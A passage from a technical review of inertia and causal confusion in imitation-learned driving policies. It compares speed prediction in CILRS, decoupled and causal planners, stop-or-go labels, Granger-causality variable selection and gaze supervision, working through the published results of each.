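If the driver changes the acceleration at a steady rate $j$, the prediction is wrong by $jt^3/6$. For a gentle change of 0.2 m/s³, the error is 0.03 metres after one second, 0.27 after two and 0.90 after three. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* reports errors of 0.31, 0.58 and 0.94 metres at the same times for VAD, a camera-based planner. By this measure, camera input brings hardly any advantage on a steady stretch of road.

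Extrapolating from a car's current speed and acceleration works perfectly while the car waits at a light, because both are zero and the car stays where it is. If the car then pulls away at 2 m/s², the prediction that it will stay there is 9 metres off after three seconds. But if only one test sample in 100 includes a departure like this, it adds only 9 centimetres to the average three-second error.

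Li, Yu and colleagues conclude in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) that ego status is enough for a leading score on nuScenes but not for driving. They attribute this to the dataset's imbalance, since about three quarters of its scenes show straight driving.

*End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that open-loop tests are valuable because they are fast, and that their problems come from the choice of test data and measures. It compares planners with and without ego status and reports results for straight driving and turns separately. In *CausalVAD*, a smaller version of VAD has an average error of 0.75 metres on straight roads and 1.07 metres in turns. A separate score for departures from a standstill would similarly help reveal inertia, although it still could not show whether the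 car restarts after its own mistaken stop.

### Separate branches and subtracted features

Recent planners try to keep ego status while preventing it from taking over. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* introduces one called AdaptiveAD. VAD mixes the car's speed and other motion data into its picture of the scene at an early stage, so every later step can use them. AdaptiveAD divides the work between two branches:

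1. The scene branch builds its view of the road from the cameras without ego status and proposes a plan.
2. The ego branch builds a view that includes ego status and proposes another plan.
3. A further network combines the two proposals, starting from a summary of the scene branch's view.

After the separation, the scene branch could no longer correct for the car's movement between frames, which blurred other vehicles. In an open-loop test on nuScenes, dividing the branches raised the average path error from 0.57 to 0.62 metres but lowered the collision rate from 0.22% to 0.15%. The designers then trained the scene branch to imitate parts of the ego branch's sharper view, which reduced the error to 0.58 metres and the collision rate to 0.08%. This training could let information about speed back into the scene branch. The designers argue that the risk is negligible because the imitation concentrates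 on the areas around other road users, but they give no measurement to support this.

Separate branches also leave the training target unchanged. The network that combines the proposals learns from the same recordings, so even if the scene branch classifies traffic lights with 95% accuracy, the combination that best fits them still keeps a stopped car stopped.

CausalVAD, from the paper of that name, applies a correction from causal inference to the smaller version of VAD. Its starting point is the formula

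$$P(Y \mid do(S)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid S, z)\,P(z),$$

where $S$ is the network's description of the scene, $Y$ is its output and $z$ is a context that influences both. The formula weights each context by how common it is overall, and not by how often it accompanies $S$ in the recordings. If other cars mostly brake at junctions, for example, a planner may learn to slow down at every junction, even an empty one.

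The contexts are not labelled in the data, so the method approximates them. It runs an already trained planner over the recordings and groups the resulting features into 10 typical patterns for objects, 3 for the map and 6 for the movement of other road users. During training, a new planner estimates how much of each feature these patterns can explain and subtracts part of it:

$$S_{\text{clean}} = S - G \odot C.$$

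Here, $C$ is the part that the patterns explain, $G$ holds learned weights that set how much of each number to remove, and $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication.

This correction does not address the cause of inertia directly. The causal graph in *CausalVAD* has no node for the car's speed. The most important context for a stopped car is the true colour of the light, but the three map patterns correspond to lane dividers, pedestrian crossings and road boundaries. Patterns drawn from the network's own features also cannot supply a colour the network has failed to recognise.

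### What happens when the speed is wrong

Both papers tested their planners by falsifying the speed input, including in closed loop on Bench2Drive. The driving scores were as follows:

| Speed given to the planner | VAD | AdaptiveAD | Smaller VAD | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True speed | 44.4 | 49.5 | 42.7 | 49.8 |
| Half the true speed | 41.2 | 45.8 | 39.2 | 45.1 |
| 1.5 times the true speed | 22.8 | 29.9 | 21.0 | 28.1 |
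| Zero | 14.6 | 19.9 | 12.1 | 18.1 |
| 100 m/s | 6.1 | 9.4 | 2.9 | 6.5 |

The new planners scored higher in every row, but they still depended heavily on the speed input. With it set to zero, AdaptiveAD kept 40% of its normal score, compared with 33% for VAD, and CausalVAD kept 36%, compared with 28% for its baseline. With it set to 100 m/s, none of the four completed any route successfully.

In open-loop tests on nuScenes with the speed input set to 100 m/s, the path error grew to about 25 times its normal size for the two baselines, but only about 11 times for the new planners. With the speed set to zero, the error grew about ninefold for all four. It rose from 0.61 to 5.54 metres for VAD, compared with 0.47 to 4.08 for AdaptiveAD, and from 0.74 to 6.94 for the smaller VAD, compared with 0.54 to 4.80 for CausalVAD. The new designs are much less affected by an absurdly high speed, but in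 relative terms they are hardly less sensitive to a reading of zero, which is the reading that matters for inertia.

Not all of that sensitivity is a sign of inertia. The closed-loop runs could have shown how much of it is, because a planner with severe inertia would stay at the starting point if its speed input always read zero. The papers report driving scores and success rates for these runs but not how long the cars stood still.

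The supplement to *CausalVAD* describes the baseline as having no ego-status inputs, which is hard to reconcile with its collapse when given a false speed. The false speed may have entered through the part of the network that aligns views from successive moments.

### Planners that reason in words

Planners built on vision-language models, which process images and text together, can take the same shortcut. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* cites studies in which such planners also did well without relying on the images. Some developers hope that making the model reason in words before it acts will make its decisions depend on the images.

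The paper tests one version of this idea on videos of road accidents. Five models learned to describe the scene and then choose whether to stop, slow down or keep going. In one variant, before choosing, they also had to explain how the accident might have been avoided. For one model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the explanations raised the success rate from 21.7% to 45.7% in cases where stopping was correct, but lowered it from 59.3% to 45.1% in cases where the car should have kept going. The explanations did not meaningfully change which parts of the images the models attended to. Masking an object in the videos changed the models' decisions about equally often whether or not that object had caused the accident.

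The explanations therefore seem to have made the models more cautious without making them look more carefully. In a car waiting at a green light, extra caution would make restarting less likely. The experiments cannot show whether it would cause a stall, because the models judged recorded videos instead of driving and could not choose to accelerate.

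## Adding speed prediction as a second training task

A policy can keep its speed input and still learn more from the camera if its image network is also trained on a task it must do without the speedometer. Codevilla and colleagues used this idea in the NoCrash study to address inertia. While their policy learned to copy the expert's controls, its image network also had to estimate the car's current speed from the camera image alone. The resulting model, CILRS, is named for conditional imitation learning, its type of image network (a ResNet) and speed prediction. It produced most of the study's results, including the 97% success rate in the empty training town.

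### One image network with two outputs

CILRS has four parts:

1. A ResNet34, a standard image network with 34 layers, turns the camera image into 512 numbers, the image features.
2. A small network turns the measured speed into another 128 numbers.
3. The control output combines both sets of numbers and computes steering, throttle and brake. The navigation command selects which of several branches it uses.
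4. The speed output receives only the image features and computes a single number, the estimated speed.

Both outputs train at the same time, and the errors of both adjust the ResNet34.

The study describes this joint training in words, without a formula or weights. *Multimodal End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2019), which shares two authors with it, uses a similar arrangement and gives the loss as

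$$\ell = \beta \sum_{k} w_k\,|\hat a_k - a_k| + (1-\beta)\,|\hat v - v|.$$

Here $\hat a_k$ is a predicted control, $a_k$ the expert's, $\hat v$ the estimated speed and $v$ the measured speed. The balance $\beta$ is 0.95, and the weights $w_k$ are 0.5 for steering, 0.45 for throttle and 0.05 for the brake. The speed error therefore has a weight of 0.05, about the same as the brake error's. OpenDILab's *Conditional Imitation Learning*, which documents a later reimplementation of CILRS, lists the same control weights and a speed weight of 0.05. The original values were therefore probably similar.

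### What the speed labels teach

Codevilla and colleagues expected the extra task to make the image features encode cues to the car's speed, such as free road, curves and the state of traffic lights. The policy could then use these cues to compute the controls and would depend less on the measured speed.

The 600-frame recording helps to explain why a weight of only 0.05 might be enough. Suppose the speed is scaled so that a stopped car has a speed of 0 and a car at its normal driving speed has a speed of 1. A policy that follows the speed rule errs only in the 5 frames in which the expert pulls away, where it brakes instead of pressing the throttle. With the weights above, its average control loss is

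$$0.95 \times (0.45 + 0.05) \times \tfrac{5}{600} \approx 0.004.$$

Better vision can reduce the control loss by at most this amount, so training on the controls does little to teach the image network about traffic lights. The speed output doesn't receive the speedometer reading. If it predicts the same speed regardless of the light, any constant between 0 and 1 gives an average error of 0.5, which adds 0.025 to the loss. If the network identifies the light with 95% accuracy and predicts 1 on green and 0 on red, the speed task adds only 0.003. Learning to identify the light therefore reduces the loss from the speed task by about 0.022, more than five times the largest possible reduction in the control loss.

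The best single speed estimate for a green light is normal driving speed, because the car is moving in 285 of the 304.5 frames in which the light reads as green. The labels look less helpful at the moment the light turns green, when the car has not moved yet and its true speed is still zero. Taken alone, such a frame would teach the image network to associate a green light with standing still.

The speed output is then wrong in the frames where the car pulls away. This error is useful because the image features indicate a scene in which cars usually drive, while the speedometer reads zero, and the control output could learn to press the throttle in response to this mismatch. An image network that also estimated the speed correctly in these frames would only duplicate the speedometer, so a low speed error on recordings does not show that the remedy works. A history policy can easily reach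 a low error by comparing successive frames, which may be one reason why copying persists in history policies trained with this task.

A single image taken at the stop line can also suggest that the car is waiting, simply because of where it is. Suppose a second car drives through on green at 35 km/h. It covers the last 5 metres before the line in about half a second, or 5 frames. Adding these to the waiting car's 295 red frames and 5 green ones gives about 24 close-up views that are read as green, and the car is moving in fewer than 5 of them. A network that recognises the stop line would therefore estimate a speed of zero there even on green. The task would then teach the false rule again in visual form, unless the network applied what it had learned about green lights from further away.

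A policy can learn good image features and still not use them to choose its controls. Training it to predict speed adds no recordings of cars pulling away, and the measured speed remains an input. In the 600-frame example, speed prediction can therefore help only if it raises the accuracy of the light reading above the 98.3% threshold, which it cannot do when the light is outside the camera's view. Codevilla and colleagues suggest, as an intuition, that speed prediction makes the policy depend less on measured speed. Their experiments provide only indirect evidence for this because they measure how well the policy drives.

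### Why this is not mediated perception

In mediated perception, a system first estimates specific facts about the scene, such as the state of a traffic light, and then uses them to decide what to do. CILRS estimates the car's own speed rather than a fact about the scene, and it doesn't use that estimate to compute the controls. Deleting the speed output after training would not change how the car drives. CILRS uses mediated perception only in the loose sense that its controls depend on image features that the speed task helped to shape.

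Codevilla and colleagues present speed prediction as a way to deal with inertia without listing the possible causes of the expert's actions. They contrast it with mediated perception, which they argue avoids inertia in theory because it models causes such as traffic lights explicitly. In practice, mediated perception may leave out some obstacles, and the policy cannot recover from a missed detection.

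In *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving*, Cultrera and colleagues incorrectly write that Codevilla and colleagues feed the model a speed estimated from the current frame. In CILRS, the only speed used to compute the controls is the measured one. A policy rebuilt from the incorrect description would lack an exact speed reading.

A predicted speed does operate the pedals in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*. The model works in four steps:

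1. An image network compresses a bird's-eye view of the scene into 128 variables.
2. A statistical test selects the variables whose past values help to predict the car's speed. Only two of the 128 pass.
3. A small network predicts the speed at the next time step from the last three values of these two variables.
4. A controller subtracts the current speed from the predicted speed. It applies the throttle if the result is positive and the brake if not.

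In this design, a stopped car pulls away whenever the predicted speed is above zero. Predicting the next speed instead of the current one also improves the labels. A car that pulls away at 2 m/s² reaches 0.2 m/s after a tenth of a second, so the label for the first green frame differs slightly from the label for a red one.

Samsami and colleagues report that their model reduced stalls by more than 75% and collisions by more than 30% compared with earlier planners. Those planners differ from it in several ways, so we cannot credit the improvement to the predicted speed alone.

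### Success with and without speed prediction

Codevilla and colleagues trained a version of their policy without the speed output and tested both versions on NoCrash. Each cell gives the success rate without speed prediction, followed by the rate with it:

| Condition | Empty | Regular traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training town, training weather | 92% → 97% | 72% → 83% | 28% → 42% |
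| Training town, new weather | 98% → 96% | 69% → 77% | 27% → 47% |
| New town, training weather | 60% → 66% | 42% → 49% | 12% → 23% |
| New town, new weather | 66% → 90% | 54% → 56% | 13% → 24% |

Speed prediction raised the success rate in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by an average of about 10 points over all 12. The paper understates the largest gap when it states that the version without speed prediction can be "up to -14%" worse. That figure is the 14-point gap in dense traffic under training conditions, where the success rate was 42% with speed prediction and 28% without it, a relative loss of a third. The same table shows a gap of 24 points in the empty new town with new weather, and the appendix shows one of 20 points in dense traffic with new weather.

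The size of the effect is still uncertain, because these averages over three test runs do not include the variation between training runs. When Codevilla and colleagues trained CILRS 12 times, that variation reached 4% in an empty town, 12% in regular traffic and 38% in dense traffic. The gains in regular and dense traffic all lie within these ranges. The 24-point gain in the empty town is well outside its range, provided that the variation is no larger in a new town with new weather.

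The 12 comparisons may also involve only one trained policy of each kind. If so, one lucky training run could explain much of the agreement among them. Codevilla and colleagues do provide a partial replication. They trained both versions on different amounts of data, tested them in the new town with new weather, and report that speed prediction can raise the success rate substantially there.

All these figures are success rates, which don't separate stalls from other failures. The study breaks down the failures of CILRS by cause but not those of the version without speed prediction. In the empty new town with new weather, failures fell from 34% without speed prediction to about 10% with it. There was no traffic to hit, so the failures that disappeared must have been time-outs or collisions with fixed objects. CILRS still hit something in 5% of these episodes and ran out of time in 4%. The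 2017 policy hit fixed objects in 67% of episodes under the same conditions and timed out in only 9%, so much of the improvement could have come from better steering.

The original CARLA test gives a slightly better indication of stalls, because a collision does not end the episode and a car fails only if it does not reach its goal in time. Speed prediction never lowered the success rate on this test, and the largest gain, from 55% to 66%, came in the new town with traffic. However, cars can also fail by taking a wrong turn or getting stuck against a wall. Each figure comes from the best of five training runs.

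Speed prediction did not eliminate inertia. Codevilla and colleagues still saw cars stall, so they call it "not a final solution". The policy trained on 100 hours of data, which ran out of time in 42% of episodes, also predicted speed. In the published version of the paper, they add that existing remedies for such biases need "more informative intermediate representations", which a network can learn or engineers can build from their knowledge of driving.

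### Whether the remedy causes collisions

Cultrera and colleagues train their policy on the reasons for stopping instead. They argue that speed prediction leads to many collisions, "likely due to overcompensation of inertia". This is plausible, since a policy that has learned to accelerate towards the usual speed for a scene might do so when an unusual obstacle is in the way.

As evidence, they list the outcomes for CILRS in the training town next to those for a simpler version of their own model. The simpler model receives the car's speed and its previous controls, but it has no task of estimating speed from the image. These are the results in dense traffic, with all types of collision added together:

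| Policy | Weather | Success | Collisions | Time-outs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | Training | 42% | 55% | 3% |
| Simpler model | Training | 30% | 54% | 16% |
| CILRS | New | 47% | 49% | 4% |
| Simpler model | New | 32% | 57% | 11% |

CILRS collided often and seldom ran out of time. But the simpler model, which doesn't predict speed, collided about as often in familiar weather and more often in new weather. In regular traffic it collided more often than CILRS in both kinds of weather (28% against 17%, and 34% against 22%). The comparison still doesn't rule out speed prediction as a cause of CILRS's collisions, because the simpler model also has a much smaller image network, with five convolutional layers.

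To test whether speed prediction increased collisions, CILRS should be compared with the same policy without the speed output, but there is no breakdown of failures for that version. Its success rates still allow a rough check. In dense traffic under training conditions, it failed in 72% of episodes, while CILRS collided in 56%, according to the original study. Speed prediction can have increased collisions only if the version without it timed out in more than 16% of episodes. In new weather, the threshold is 24%. A policy with severe inertia could time out that often, but these rates are higher than those of the simpler model, which Cultrera and colleagues present as an example of the inertia problem.

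Even an increase in collisions would not prove that the policy had become reckless, because a car that no longer stalls drives further and meets more traffic. A fair test would count collisions per kilometre. It would also need to compare more than one pair of policies, since two CILRS policies that differed only in their random seed showed the same pattern, with one having fewer time-outs but more collisions than the other.

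The low rate of time-outs also makes CILRS look better than it is, because it crossed nearly half of the lights in the empty training town on red and so had fewer stops to restart from. The comparison by Cultrera and colleagues leaves out the new town, where time-outs were more common.

### Later policies with and without a speed output

Some later versions of CILRS move the speed output to where it can do little good. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* (2021) uses CILRS to imitate Roach, an expert that learned to drive by trial and error in the simulator. Its network combines the image features with the measured speed before predicting speed, so the speed output can reproduce the measurement without learning anything from the image. The loss has the same form as before, so the change isn't visible in the formula.

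The study's baseline, which imitated a scripted expert, succeeded in 88% of episodes in dense traffic under training conditions but in only 29% in new weather. In a new town with new weather, it was very often blocked. The researchers attribute this to reflections in puddles, which the simulator rendered incorrectly, so the result is not clear evidence of inertia. It also can't show how well the original speed task works, because the input to the speed output already contained the answer.

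Chuang and colleagues kept the speed prediction task in their experiments on copying, even though they had set the speed input to zero. Their policies had no measured speed to rely on, so the task could not serve its original purpose. It could still teach the image network about the scene, or about the car's own motion if the network saw several frames.

CIL++, the direct successor to CILRS, still receives the measured speed but has no speed output. Xiao, Codevilla and colleagues (2023), who introduced the policy in *Scaling Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving with Multi-View Attention Learning*, left out speed prediction because they did not observe the inertia problem. Their loss is the absolute error in steering and in a combined scale for throttle and brake.

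CIL++ learned from 15 hours of driving in Town 1 and was tested in Town 2 in new weather. It completed all episodes in the empty town and 99% in regular traffic. It never ran a red light in the empty town, and a permanent stall would have made an episode fail, so it evidently stopped at lights and started again. After training on several towns, it covered an average of 98% of the route distance in a larger unseen town. A policy that receives its own speed and learns by ordinary behaviour cloning can therefore restart reliably without speed prediction.

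Xiao and colleagues had also changed several other things. CIL++ has three cameras that together cover 180 degrees, compared with 100 degrees for CILRS, and its images have a higher resolution. An attention mechanism lets the network relate distant parts of the three images. The demonstrations came from Roach, which drives in a more varied way than CARLA's scripted expert.

Xiao and colleagues explain this mainly by the cameras, since a narrow view may no longer include the traffic light once the car has stopped close to it. In a test with regular traffic, CIL++ succeeded in 52% of episodes with a 100-degree view and in 100% with a 180-degree view. But the narrow version also had fewer than half as many pixels, and many of its infractions involved leaving the lane or hitting fixed objects. They did not count stalls in this test or train CIL++ with a speed output for comparison.

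The result still agrees with the 600-frame example, in which a stopped car restarts once the policy can classify the light accurately enough. It is therefore worth checking whether the light is visible in images recorded at the stop line before adding a speed output.

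## Training the policy on the reasons for stopping

With speed prediction, the image network must learn on its own which parts of a scene matter. Other researchers train the policy on the expert's reasons for stopping, or use a statistical test to look for those reasons. More recent work uses clues from the driver's gaze or from the car's own perception system.

### Stop or go first, controls second

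*Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Cultrera et al.) describes a policy that decides in two stages. The policy receives one camera image and the car's state, which consists of the speed and the steering, throttle and brake values from the previous step.

1. A small image network turns the image into 72 patches. The four state values become one further item, the state token.
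2. The first stage is a transformer, a network that learns how much each item should draw on the others. From the updated state token it estimates three numbers between 0 and 1, which indicate whether the expert is stopping for a traffic light, a pedestrian or another vehicle.
3. The second stage receives this updated token and sets the steering, throttle and brake.

Training compares each estimate $S_k$ with its label $\bar S_k$, where $k$ stands for lights, pedestrians or other vehicles. It also compares the controls $s$, $t$ and $b$ (steering, throttle and brake) with the expert's:

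$$\mathcal{L}_{SG} = \tfrac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} |S_k-\bar S_k|$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{c} = 0.5\,|s-\bar s| + 0.45\,|t-\bar t| + 0.05\,|b-\bar b|$$

$$\mathcal{L} = 0.8\,\mathcal{L}_c + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{SG} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{CCM}$$

The last term comes from a small network that the researchers trained beforehand to predict the car's next speed from its controls. The term discourages contradictory outputs, such as throttle and brake together, and is not used once the policy drives.

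The first stage still receives the car's speed, so it could rely on speed as a shortcut. In the 600-frame recording, predicting the traffic-light label from speed alone is wrong only in the 5 frames where the car pulls away. Correcting those frames would lower the total loss by $0.1 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{5}{600}$, or about 0.0003, compared with a reduction of about 0.022 from speed prediction in the same recording.

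Separate labels for each reason make the shortcut less useful. Suppose the car spends half of its 300 stopped frames at a red light and half behind another car. The speed shows that the car has stopped but not why, so a guess from speed alone has an average error of 0.5 on both labels in those frames. This adds about 0.017 to the total loss, which the network can remove only by using the image. The network could still label every stop with no car ahead as a stop for a red light, without learning to recognise the light's colour.

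The policy seems to have learned more than that. In the empty training town it crossed 14% of lights on red, compared with 38% for a version without the first stage. In a new town with new weather, the figures were 52% and 75%. Cultrera and colleagues also list 27% and 64% for CILRS, but these are the better results from two CILRS policies trained on different amounts of data.

### Noise on the car's state

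During training, the researchers add zero-mean random noise to the state token. The standard deviation is 0.1 for the controls, which range from 0 to 1, and 1 for the speed, which ranges from 0 to 10. They do this to expose the policy to combinations of speed and controls that the recordings lack.

Noise of this size blurs the difference between standing still and the first second of pulling away, but it cannot hide whether the car is standing still or driving at normal speed. If the speed is in metres per second and the car accelerates at 2 m/s², that second adds 10 frames with throttle to the 600-frame example, and the policy reads 9.5 of them as green. If the policy could not tell these frames from the stopped ones at all, throttle would be correct in 14.25 of the 29 frames with a green reading, or 49% instead of 24%, though the real effect must be smaller. The previous brake value remains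 easy to read through noise of 0.1, so a policy can still learn to keep braking because it was braking before.

Leaving out the noise hardly changed the success rate in dense traffic in familiar weather (48% against 50%), but in new weather the rate fell from 52% to 36%. The correlation between open-loop error, measured on held-out recordings, and driving success was −0.64 without the noise and −0.92 with it, so the noise also made open-loop error a better predictor of success. The researchers did not count stalls without the noise, so its effect on inertia is unknown.

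### How far stalls fell

Stalls became much rarer with the first stage in place. The table gives the share of NoCrash episodes in the training town that ended in inertia, using the 8-second rule:

| Weather | Traffic | Without first stage | With first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Empty | 17% | 1% |
| Training | Regular | 9% | 1% |
| Training | Dense | 16% | 6% |
| New | Empty | 40% | 8% |
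| New | Regular | 20% | 2% |
| New | Dense | 22% | 4% |

The new-weather figures are twice the time-out rates for both the new policy and the baseline, so their absolute size is doubtful. The relative reduction is the same with either set of numbers, between 80% and 90%.

In dense traffic, collisions fell from 54% to 44% of episodes in familiar weather and stayed about level in new weather (57% before, 56% after). This is good evidence that the policy did not simply become more likely to press the throttle.

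It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the labels. Without the stop-or-go loss, success in dense traffic under training conditions fell from 50% to 28%. But it also fell to 28% without the term that discourages contradictory controls, and to 20% when random numbers replaced the car's state. The stall counts cover only the complete policy and the one-stage version, and the tables don't show how much results varied between training runs.

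The choice of baseline also makes the method look more effective, because the baseline stalled often. In familiar weather, the two-stage policy ran out of time in 1%, 1% and 6% of episodes in empty, regular and dense traffic, compared with 1%, 0% and 3% for CILRS, which uses speed prediction. Stop-or-go labels therefore fixed the baseline's stalling, but they did not prevent stalls better than speed prediction did in the training town. The two-stage policy did complete more episodes in traffic than CILRS, with a much smaller image network.

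### What the labels cost on real roads

In CARLA, a scripted expert can record what it is stopping for, so nobody has to label the reasons by hand. On real roads, somebody has to work out the reason afterwards. Honda did this by hand for the 104-hour driving dataset described in *Toward Driving Scene Understanding* (2018). One of the dataset's four annotation layers gives the cause of the driver's reaction and distinguishes six causes, including red lights.

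Li, Chan and Chen (2020), in *Who Make Drivers Stop?*, tried to find the causes in the same dataset with far less human work. They trained a model on only "go" and "stop" labels, then erased one road user at a time from the video. They took the cause to be the road user whose removal most increased the model's score for "go". By their more lenient measure, the method identified the right cause in 93% of stops in congestion, but in only 49% of stops for crossing vehicles and 36% of those for pedestrians.

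The method cannot provide labels for traffic lights, because Li and colleagues assume that every cause is a vehicle or a pedestrian. They also point out a difficulty with queues, since removing the car in front would not make a driver waiting behind it at a red light go. The answers also come from a learned driving model, which may itself have learned a false rule.

*CASCADE* (Schmalfuss, Paschalidou and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts needed between half an hour and two hours to annotate each 20-second clip in full. At that rate, 10 hours of driving, the amount on which Cultrera and colleagues trained, would take between 900 and 3,600 hours to annotate. Three stop labels should take much less time, because the CASCADE annotators also traced the actions of every relevant road user and the links between them.

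Labeling only the moments of decision saves effort. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a planner from NVIDIA that writes out its reasons before it plans a path, was trained on data labeled this way. For a departure at a traffic light, the label goes half a second before the car starts to move or on the first green frame, whichever is later. Such frames get little weight in ordinary training. Human annotators may name only causes visible in the two seconds before that moment, so that they do not explain a decision by something that happened later. People supply or check about 10% of the labels, and a language model writes the rest.

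A model can learn to state the right reason without acting on it. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found no correlation between the quality of models' answers about a scene and the quality of their driving response. When told to assume that something in the scene was different, most models either overreacted or kept to their original path. Written reasons therefore have to be checked against the driving itself, just as image features do.

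A perception system that the car already has can supply labels without manual work. Sudhakar and colleagues used one to train their planner to report the light's colour and the position of the stop line. In open-loop tests, the share of cases in which the planned path wrongly crossed the stop line on red fell from 7.3% to 6.8%. But the planner also stopped more often at green lights where the human driver went on, with the rate rising from 3.2% to 4.0%. Also giving extra weight to braking and departures reduced this rate only to 3.9%.

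These differences are small and have no error margins, but the second is the opposite of what a remedy for inertia should produce. One possible reason is that the labels describe the light and not the driver's response to it. The planner still has to learn what to do on green from the recorded paths, in which a stationary car mostly stays stationary. The path error did not improve for frames in which the car was stationary near a light or stop line.

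### Searching for the causes of speed

*Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving*, by Samsami and colleagues, needs no labels. It predicts the car's next speed from two of the 128 variables that describe the scene. Its image network, a variational autoencoder, learns to compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. Training also pushes each number to describe a separate property of the scene.

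The test that selects the two variables relies on Granger causality, named after the economist Clive Granger. Let $\sigma_Y(h \mid \Omega^t)$ be the mean squared error of the best prediction of $Y$, made $h$ steps ahead from all the information $\Omega^t$ available at time $t$. A series $X$ Granger-causes $Y$ if, for some $h$,

$$\sigma_Y(h \mid \Omega^t) < \sigma_Y\big(h \mid \Omega^t \setminus \{X^i\}_{i=0}^{t}\big).$$

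The predictions get worse when the past of $X$ is missing. Here $Y$ is the car's speed, and $X$ is each of the 128 variables in turn.

To see what the two selected variables stood for, the researchers changed one at a time and looked at the rebuilt image. Changing the first mainly shifted the cars ahead of and behind the policy's own car, and changing the second altered the number of cars ahead. Both are sensible things for a driver to respond to.

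The following results come from 100 tasks in each town. The first two rows are earlier planners, Deep Imitative Model and Robust Imitative Planning, and the last two are variants of the new model:

| Policy | Stalls, Town 1 | Collisions, Town 1 | Stalls, Town 2 | Collisions, Town 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Imitative Model | 40% | 25% | 30% | 44% |
| Robust Imitative Planning | 42% | 35% | 43% | 40% |
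| Causal Imitative Model | 6% | 14% | 7% | 31% |
| With all 128 variables | 4% | 18% | 4% | 38% |
| With an ordinary autoencoder | 77% | 4% | 68% | 12% |

Stalls fell by more than 75% relative to both planners in both towns, as claimed. Collisions fell by more than 30%, as claimed, in Town 1, where the model trained, but in Town 2 they fell by 30% and 23% relative to the two planners. Averaged over the two towns, collisions fell by 35% and 40%.

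The fourth row raises doubts about the causal explanation for the drop in stalls. A version that skipped the test and used all 128 variables stalled slightly less often than the version with the two selected ones. Selecting variables may have reduced collisions, though the differences of 4 and 7 points are small for 100 tasks. Selection also helped a little when the researchers moved the model to a third town and retrained it on only 100 samples, with 20% stalls and 9% collisions, against 22% and 16% for the full set.

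A simpler but incomplete explanation for the low stall rates is that neither version uses the car's current speed to predict its next speed. Only the controller receives the current speed, as in the planners that leave speed to a controller, so the speed predictor cannot learn directly from the current speed that a stopped car should stay stopped. The version with an ordinary autoencoder has the same arrangement but stalled in most tasks, which suggests that the speed predictor also needs a clear description of the traffic.

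### Why predictive help is not causation

*Estimating Granger Causality with Unobserved Confounders via Deep Latent-Variable Recurrent Neural Network* (2019) explains that if a hidden series affects $X$ after two steps and $Y$ after four, the past of $X$ will help to predict $Y$ even if $X$ has no effect on $Y$. On the road, the hidden series could be a traffic light. A car in the next lane brakes for the red light a moment before the expert does. If the data omit the light, the other car's braking predicts the expert's and passes the Granger causality test, although the expert would have stopped even if the other car had not braked.

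Granger causality amounts to real causation only if the data include every common cause, a condition called causal sufficiency. *Causal Lag Structure Discovery in Confounded Time Series via Orthogonalized Adaptive Estimation* (2026) says this condition connects statements about prediction to statements about mechanisms. The output of a standard test does not show when the condition fails. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) warns that researchers often use the method as a black box that "always outputs a result".

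Samsami and colleagues write that the test identifies true causes if "we are observing all the variables that may have influences" on the target. Yet their image of the surroundings leaves out the traffic lights. They argue in a footnote that the lights made a negligible difference because, in their busy towns, at least one car usually stood in front of theirs near a light.

That may be true of their recordings, but it limits what the stall rates can show. Although a car in a queue can restart by following the car ahead, the first car has no car to follow, and this model cannot detect that the light has changed. The tables also do not count red lights run, so a policy that ignored the lights would score no worse unless it hit another car.

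### Using the driver's gaze

Drivers usually look at what they are responding to, which makes their gaze a possible substitute for labels. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, recorded people's eye movements while they drove in CARLA. For each frame they made a mask $g_i$ that is bright where the driver looked and dark elsewhere. It also includes fainter spots for the frames just before and after. An extra loss then pulls the activity of the image network towards the mask:

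$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{BC} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i}\big\lVert \phi(\psi(o_i)) - g_i \big\rVert^2$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{BC}$ is the ordinary behaviour cloning loss, $\psi$ is the image network, and $\phi$ turns its activity into a map the size of the image. $N$ is the number of frames and $M$ the number of values in a mask. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.0001 for driving. The policy needs no gaze data once it is driving.

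The argument for the method assumes that a driver's gaze depends only on the true causes of the driver's actions. Banayeeanzade and colleagues concede that this does not always hold, since experts get distracted too. Li and colleagues were more sceptical in 2020, calling gaze intrinsically noisy and noting that people may look at things that do not influence their driving. For example, a driver waiting at a red light may look at shop windows.

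For the driving experiment, the researchers chose the 10 of the 44 Bench2Drive tasks most likely to cause causal confusion and recorded 20 demonstrations of each, for a total of 71 minutes of driving. The gaze loss raised the driving score by 8.2% on routes from the training set and by 8.5% on unseen routes with different weather and lighting. The paper's headline figure of 76% is how much larger this gain was than the next-best method's, which was therefore a little under 5%. Each figure is based on a single trained policy and a sample of 40 routes.

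The study did not measure stalls. In tests on Atari games, the average gain over plain cloning was 13% in the normal games and 27% when the screen also displayed the previous action, so gaze helps steer a network away from a misleading part of the image. But a gaze mask cannot mark a speed reading as irrelevant if the reading enters the network as a number, because it is not part of the image. The researchers also say that their method is not designed for the copycat problem. At best, it could help with inertia as speed prediction does, by helping the network read the traffic light better.

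Recording a driver's gaze is harder outside a laboratory, because the driver's head moves and the scene is not on a monitor. *FocusDrive* (2026) partly avoids this problem by training a planner on labels for the objects that deserve attention. Software proposes the labels and people review them, which brings back some of the labelling work that gaze recordings were supposed to save.

### Learning from the car's own perception

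Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision*, blame causal confusion on the expert's recorded path. It contains small deviations that come from driving style or imprecise control, and a policy may try to explain them by something in the scene. They therefore let the planner's own perception outputs correct the training target, using three extra losses:

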